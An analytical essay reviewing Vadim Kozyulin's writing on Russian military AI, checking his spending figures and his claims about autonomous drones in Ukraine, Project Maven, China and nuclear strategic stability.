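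On another slide, Kozyulin reports that the US agency for satellite intelligence now processes nearly a petabyte of imagery a day. That would fill a 12-petabyte store in about two weeks, so the American figure is useless as a description of the present. The agency is separate from the Pentagon's command centre, but that separation is part of the problem with comparing two buildings when data and computing are spread over many.

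The Center's storage and speed are also poor measures of the quality of its advice. It had been running for a little over seven years when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and CSIS notes that early assessments of that campaign found institutional rigidity and poor use of technology. The Center didn't prevent these problems, but they don't show that its software gave bad recommendations.

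### Crisis decisions and Burenok's doubts

In the 2018 article, Kozyulin considers what such centres might lead to. He argues that people take too long to assess a situation, so governments will hand more of the assessment to machines. Each step is reasonable on its own. Software first collects the data, then summarizes it, then recommends a response, and finally drafts and ranks the options. By the end, he writes, people may have "just one button to press" to approve what the machine has decided. He adds in the 2019 paper that the handover might result from a technical decision that nobody quite noticed making, rather than a political or military one.

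This is probably the best argument in his account of command systems, because it holds even if no government wants to give up control. A leader can keep the formal right to refuse and still lack the time to check the recommendation. Participants in the UN workshop raised a related worry, that people under time pressure tend to reject information that contradicts the machine's output.

AI might not shorten the time leaders have to decide. Jennifer Spindel, in her introduction to the same collection, observes that faster systems could both increase and decrease it. If software reads satellite images in one minute instead of ten, leaders have nine more minutes to think, unless weapons have become faster by as much. Kozyulin conceded in 2018 that the world had a huge number of sensors reporting threats before they materialize. The danger lies in how governments use the time they save, and he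 offers no evidence of how the Russian Center uses it.

Kozyulin cites Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences, as evidence that Russia is cautious. In a 2018 article, Burenok warned of design errors, physical damage and hostile software in AI systems, and thought it almost impossible to write algorithms suited to every combat scenario. He believed AI should only prepare initial information for the commander.

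Requiring AI to be ready for every scenario is too strict a standard for weapons generally. No officer meets it, and a program that follows a moving vehicle for ten seconds doesn't need to. Burenok's objection is stronger for nuclear crises, which are rare and unlike one another, so there are few past cases to learn from or test against. His proposed limit is also weaker than it looks, because software that selects the commander's initial information already influences the decision. The commander can't weigh what the software left out.

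Kozyulin draws too broad a conclusion from Burenok's view. He writes that the Russian military is "rather reluctant" to introduce AI, but cites only this one scientist as evidence. Two pages earlier, he wrote that the military had already learned to fight better with AI.

### What the war in Ukraine has added

Kozyulin gave his 2026 lecture four years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, but the text of his slides mentions the war only once, to date a change in the management of an American program. The slides cover drones in Nagorno-Karabakh and Israel's targeting software in Gaza, but not Russia's use of drones in Ukraine, though he may have said more aloud. This is a serious omission because the war offers far better evidence on Russian military AI than anything he had in 2019. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, quoted by the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, attributes up to 70 percent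 of the weapons and equipment lost in the war to aerial drones.

On the ground, simple robots have displaced the models advertised before the war. Bendett reports that the basic Kuryer, which volunteers developed, costs around $11,000, compared with some $70,000 for the Platforma-M, an earlier Defence Ministry robot. Several Kuryers attacked Ukrainian trenches in March 2024, and Ukrainian drones destroyed them. The small robots Bendett found in use by May 2024 were all remotely controlled.

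AI has spread further in aerial drones, though in a limited form. The Molniya began as a foam-and-plywood strike drone costing about $300. Its operator locks onto a target, and a small computer then tracks that patch of the camera image by its contrast and movement, so the attack continues even if jamming cuts the link. The computer can't tell a tank from a tractor. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet, which costs around $50,000.

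V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in mid-2025 had mobile-network modems, which an operator could have used. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, but carried an Nvidia computer that could run image-recognition software. CSIS also reports that V2Us select targets independently and use visual markings to coordinate in groups.

The missing modem is good evidence that nobody steers the later drones in flight, but a drone without a radio could still be flying to coordinates set before launch. The evidence that the drones choose their own targets comes from the onboard computer and from their behavior, which is described mostly by Ukrainian specialists. CSIS's judgment that they "likely" do so seems about right.

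If this is correct, the V2U is a much better example of a LAWS than the Uran-9 or any other Russian system on Kozyulin's slides. It also supports his earlier point that jamming creates demand for autonomy. But the drone is hard to reconcile with his legal position, because CSIS reports that Russia has kept using it despite civilian casualties. In the same lecture, he also said that operators must be able to abort a mission in an emergency, which is impossible with a weapon that has no radio link.

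## Where he places Russia against the United States and China

Kozyulin argued in 2019 that Russia lagged in military AI and could not match American spending, but that it still should not economize, because "today's savings could result in a catastrophic strategic loss tomorrow". As evidence of the lag, he reports that the Russian arms industry itself believed its engineers had to redouble their efforts in areas such as drone swarms after two decades of neglect. His warning about savings has much weaker support, a quotation from Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, who said that countries without AI would be poorer, weaker and sicker. Benioff was hardly neutral, since Salesforce was then buying AI companies.

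The claim about spending rests mainly on one comparison. Its conclusion is right, but its main number is almost certainly wrong.

### The 687 million rubles

The 2019 paper compares Russian military research spending of 687 million rubles (about $11 million) in fiscal 2016 with $69.04 billion for the United States in 2019. The U.S. figure is roughly 6,300 times the Russian one. Kozyulin's 2026 slides repeat the Russian figure.

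The mismatch of years matters little. The United States reported $64.1 billion of military research for fiscal 2015 in the national filings collected by the United Nations (2016), so matching the years more closely would shrink the gap by less than a tenth. The Russian number is harder to trace, because in the same collection Russia reported total military spending of 2.9 trillion rubles but left the research line blank. The next year's collection, the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2017), covers fiscal 2016 and includes 41 governments, but not Russia. The UN posts late filings online, and Kozyulin's slides cite its online database, so he may have found the figure there.

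Even if Russia did file the figure, it can't be a real total. It would mean that Russia spent about one ruble in 4,200 of its 2015 budget on military research, while the United States spent one dollar in nine. Switzerland reported 144.6 million francs, more than ten times the Russian figure, even though Russia was developing hypersonic missiles.

The likely explanation is secrecy. Kozyulin mentions that secret items made up 3 trillion rubles, or 16.9 percent of spending, in the draft federal budget for 2019, but he doesn't adjust his comparison for them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists applied defence research among the highly classified parts of the budget. SIPRI's *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper 2026) reports an unclassified line of 25.1 billion rubles for such research in 2025. Even after allowing for prices roughly doubling since 2016, this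 line alone is about 17 times Kozyulin's figure. There were also 10.7 trillion rubles of classified defence spending with no breakdown.

No reliable total for Russian military research spending is public. About 70 percent of classified spending went to defence in 2016, according to *Government expenditure in Russia increases despite the crisis* (Wiśniewska and Domańska, 2016). The same share of Kozyulin's 3 trillion rubles is 2.1 trillion, or about $32 billion at the 2019 exchange rate. The table shows possible totals for research, using assumed shares of 5, 10 and 20 percent of that money.

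| Assumed research share of secret defence spending | Russian research, 2019 | Ratio of US to Russian research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.6 billion | 43 to 1 |
| 10% | $3.2 billion | 21 to 1 |
| 20% | $6.5 billion | 11 to 1 |

Total military spending provides another check on the ratio. The United States spent $611 billion in 2016 and Russia spent $69.2 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Overtakes Saudi Arabia in Military Spending* (2017), a ratio of about 9 to 1. If both countries spent the same share on research, the research ratio would also be about 9 to 1. A ratio between roughly 10 to 1 and 40 to 1 is therefore defensible, but thousands to 1 is not. The real gap is probably narrower than the dollar figures suggest because Russian engineers cost less. Kozyulin's conclusion that Russia cannot match the Pentagon holds anywhere in this range.

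None of these figures is for AI alone. Kozyulin reports that DARPA planned to spend up to $2 billion on AI from 2019 to 2024, which is not far above the $1.4 billion ceiling Russia announced for its federal AI project. This doesn't show that the countries were close, since the first sum covers only one Pentagon agency and the second is largely civilian. But it does mean that a research total of $69 billion is a poor measure of the gap in AI.

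### What has happened to the budget

Kozyulin saw a "difficult choice" between falling military spending and keeping up with the leading states. He cited SIPRI figures showing that Russian spending fell 19 percent in 2017 and another 3.5 percent in 2018. The 2017 figure exaggerates the decline because a one-off payment inflated the 2016 total. Late that year, the government paid about $11.8 billion of its debts to arms producers, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia is now world's third largest spender on military*. Cooper, who leaves such payments out, puts the 2017 fall at 8.2 percent after inflation. Spending was already rising again in 2019, when Kozyulin was writing.

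The full-scale invasion ended the period of restraint. By Cooper's figures, military spending rose in real terms by 30 percent in 2022, 19 percent in 2023, 38 percent in 2024 and 6.1 percent in 2025, when it reached about 16 trillion rubles. Its share of the economy rose from 3.6 percent in 2021 to 7.5 percent. In dollars, Russia spent $190 billion in 2025, against $954 billion for the United States and $336 billion for China, according to The Insider's *SIPRI report shows Russia’s military spending rose to $190 billion in 2025*. The United States therefore spent about five times as much as Russia, down from about nine times in 2016.

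Russia doesn't necessarily have more money for AI research. Cooper calculates from the defence minister's figures that the war took 5.1 percent of GDP in 2025, while the ministry's other spending fell from 2.7 to 2.2 percent. The budget line for unclassified research is due to grow by less than forecast inflation in 2026. Classified research may be growing faster, but the budget doesn't show it.

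Total military spending is also set to fall by 13 percent in real terms under the 2026 budget, but this may not happen. Kluge (2026) reports in *Russian military spending surges by 30% in early 2026* that spending ran 30 percent higher in the first months of the year, though he notes that the state may have paid for arms contracts earlier than usual. The difficult choice Kozyulin describes still exists, but the war is now the main competing demand on research money.

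### State institutes, private firms and chips

Kozyulin attributes the lag partly to money, but he also argues that useful military AI increasingly comes from commercial products. For example, an algorithm that recognizes obstacles for a driverless car can do the same for a combat vehicle, and civilian customers pay much of the development cost. The United States can draw on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He says Russia has few equivalents because state institutes account for 72 percent of research spending and employ about 80 percent of researchers.

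Those two percentages come from a January 2013 article, so they were already six years old. His other figures come from the state's December 2016 science strategy. Russia's high-tech goods made up about 0.4 percent of world exports, innovative products were 8–9 percent of total output, and virtually no technology passed between defence and civilian industry.

The figures from the strategy support Kozyulin better than the 72 percent figure does. A state institute can do excellent research, and DARPA is a state agency too. Russia had difficulty turning results into products, which the low share of innovative output measures more directly. However, all these figures describe the whole economy rather than AI specifically.

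The war has since weakened Kozyulin's point about transfer, at least for small machines such as the Kuryer and the Lancet. These owe much to volunteers and civilian software, the kind of dual-use work he found missing in 2019. There is no comparable evidence for submarines, heavy aircraft or missiles, where large state companies still dominate.

A more serious gap in his explanation is the supply of chips. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2026 slides discuss it, although Russia's V2U drones carry American-designed chips. A drone needs only one small board to run a trained recognition program, whereas training a large model takes thousands of processors working together for weeks. A buyer can probably get the boards through intermediaries, but equipping a large data centre that way is much harder.

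More active private firms therefore cannot fix the limits that dependence on foreign chips places on Russia. This dependence also complicates Putin's demand that defence rely only on domestic AI, since a program written in Moscow may still run on foreign hardware. The national target for computing capacity in 2030 is almost fourteen times the starting level, so the strategy's success depends heavily on where Russia gets its processors.

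### The United States in 2026

The lecture covers the United States in much more detail than Russia. According to Kozyulin's slides, US spending on military research rose 129.1 percent between 2010 and 2024, from $63.3 billion to $145 billion, while the whole military budget rose 26.4 percent. Research's share of the budget grew from 9.2 to 16.6 percent. He concludes that the Pentagon is deliberately moving money from current weapons to the next generation.

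Kozyulin doesn't mention inflation on the slide. US consumer prices rose by roughly 44 percent over those years, so in real terms research spending grew by nearer 60 percent and the military budget as a whole shrank. That strengthens his point about priorities, though it makes the growth less dramatic. He also notes on the slide that the United States named China as the main challenge in its 2022 defence strategy. Much of this research is therefore aimed at a contest in which Russia is not the main opponent.

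His main example of American military AI is Project Maven. The Pentagon started it in 2017, when analysts were spending 80 percent of their time looking through images. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after about 3,100 employees signed a protest letter. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over and built the Maven Smart System, which detects possible targets in drone video and combines them with other battlefield data. In 2026, according to the slides, Maven became a "program of record", meaning it has an established place in the Pentagon's budget.

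The slides give two figures for Maven's cost. One slide lists $1.3 billion in a table of company contracts, beside Palantir's name and the years 2025–2029, so this figure covers one supplier's contract. Another slide gives $13 billion as Maven's multi-year budget, without a source or dates. The larger figure may include computing, staff and other contractors, but it is exactly ten times the contract figure, so a misplaced decimal point is possible.

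Maven's earlier budget provides a rough check on these figures. Kozyulin says the program received $230 million in fiscal 2021, after which its budget became secret. Five years at that rate would cost $1.15 billion, while $13 billion over five years would mean $2.6 billion a year. That increase is conceivable, since he also reports that the data Maven sent to commanders grew tenfold in 2024. But only the $1.3 billion figure has a stated scope, and it is safer to quote.

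Project Maven illustrates Kozyulin's structural argument better than the budget totals do. When Google left the project, the Pentagon found another capable company. Ties between the US military and technology companies have since become closer. In June 2025, the US Army swore in four senior technology figures from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as part-time lieutenant colonels. Kozyulin does not name a Russian equivalent to these ties.

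### China

Kozyulin barely compares Russia with China. The body of his 2019 paper mentions China once, as a country where the state draws commercial companies into military work, as it does in the United States. He describes no Chinese program, institution or weapon. The Chinese paper in the same collection also gives no Chinese examples of automated weapons, only American, Israeli, Russian and French ones.

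The 2026 slides add a few names, including a Chinese escort drone and a fighter under development. In the table of military research spending, China's entry is "N/A", with a note that only defence budget totals are available. For AI, the slides cite former EU foreign policy chief Josep Borrell on private investment in 2023: €62.5 billion in the United States, €9 billion in Europe and €7.3 billion in China. These figures leave out state money, so they are a poor guide to China, where the state pays for much of the work. Kozyulin should be alert to this, since his account of Russian research emphasizes the state's dominance.

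A fuller comparison would need an estimated range for Chinese military research, like the one above for Russia. It would also need to establish which companies supply the Chinese forces, how many advanced processors they can obtain, and which autonomous weapons are in service rather than on display. Combat experience matters too, and Russia has an advantage there after years of war. The comparison would also have to cover how far Russian drone makers rely on Chinese parts, because a supplier can hold a rival back or help it catch up.

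Without this work, Kozyulin's claim that Russia trails "the leading states" is in practice a claim about the United States.

### From a rival's AI to Poseidon

The consequences of lagging are the most original part of his comparison. He starts from a Soviet-American statement of June 1990, which defined strategic stability as a relation in which neither side, even in a crisis, has a serious opportunity or incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Arms race stability means that neither has an incentive to build up its strategic arsenal. Kozyulin thinks that military AI could damage both. His argument runs as follows:

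1. A rival's AI threatens the forces a country needs for nuclear retaliation. Unmanned ships could track its submarines, better targeting could let small precision weapons destroy its command posts, and automated defences could shoot down its missiles.
2. The weaker country can't afford to match these systems.
3. It chooses an asymmetric response, a different kind of weapon that gets around the rival's advantage. Kozyulin's example is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that he says can carry a warhead of up to 100 megatons against ports and coastal cities.
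4. The rival now faces a more destructive threat and arms itself further, so both countries are less safe.

The first step needs less proof than it seems to because, as Jennifer Spindel points out in her introduction, the mere perception that a country can make the oceans transparent is destabilizing. Sea Hunter, an American unmanned ship for tracking submarines, is far from providing that capability, though the slides say it can stay at sea for 90 days and costs a tenth as much to build as a crewed ship. Kozyulin's example of missile defence fits Spindel's point. The Russian military repeatedly said that the American system posed no threat to its nuclear forces, while its own doubts grew.

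Poseidon is weaker evidence for the third step. Kozyulin cites no Russian official who linked it to a rival's AI, and he attributes Russia's other new weapons, chiefly hypersonic missiles, to American missile defence. Poseidon shows how Russia may respond to a technology it cannot match, but not that AI has already provoked such a response. It is also an odd example of doing without AI, because radio hardly penetrates seawater and a drone that crosses an ocean submerged must do much of its own navigation.

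The conclusion that both sides become less safe depends on which kind of stability one means. Kozyulin distinguishes arms race stability from crisis stability but doesn't apply the distinction to Poseidon, his own example. Poseidon is bad for arms race stability because it gives the United States a reason to build new defences. It could still make a crisis more stable, since a government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to fire first, and a slow underwater weapon is of little use for a surprise attack on missile silos. But a nuclear weapon travelling out of contact may be impossible to recall.

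Spindel offers a case that fits his conclusion better. A country that fears for its command posts might put its forces on higher alert and authorize officers in advance to launch nuclear weapons. This is inexpensive and may deter an attack for a while, but it makes accidental use more likely.

By 2026, his account no longer included Poseidon, Russia's underwater drone. The slides describe American and Israeli underwater drones in detail but not the Russian one, so students would have seen the threats that might provoke Russia but not Russia's response.

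### Cheap drones as the weaker side's answer

Kozyulin calls asymmetric response a "loser strategy" and illustrates it only with nuclear weapons. A weaker country has other choices, and AI may be one of them. In his 2019 paper, he writes that inexpensive, expendable drones could find and destroy key parts of an enemy's command and defence systems "with relatively little cost". He treats these drones as another threat that fuels the arms race, and doesn't consider that the weaker country might use them.

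Ukraine, with far fewer resources than Russia, has turned to cheap strike drones, and so has Russia. AI in these drones narrows the gap between rich and poor armies, because one drone can threaten a vehicle worth thousands of times as much. A country with such drones has less need for exotic nuclear weapons to hold its own in a conventional war.

This objection doesn't address the nuclear threats in Kozyulin's argument, because short-range drones cannot protect a submarine from being followed or restore a government's confidence that its missiles will get through. Cheap drones give a weaker country an alternative to weapons like Poseidon, but they can also make a government fear for its nuclear forces, which is where Kozyulin's chain of reactions begins. In June 2025, for example, Ukraine used small drones launched from trucks to attack long-range bombers, part of Russia's nuclear force,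 at several air bases.
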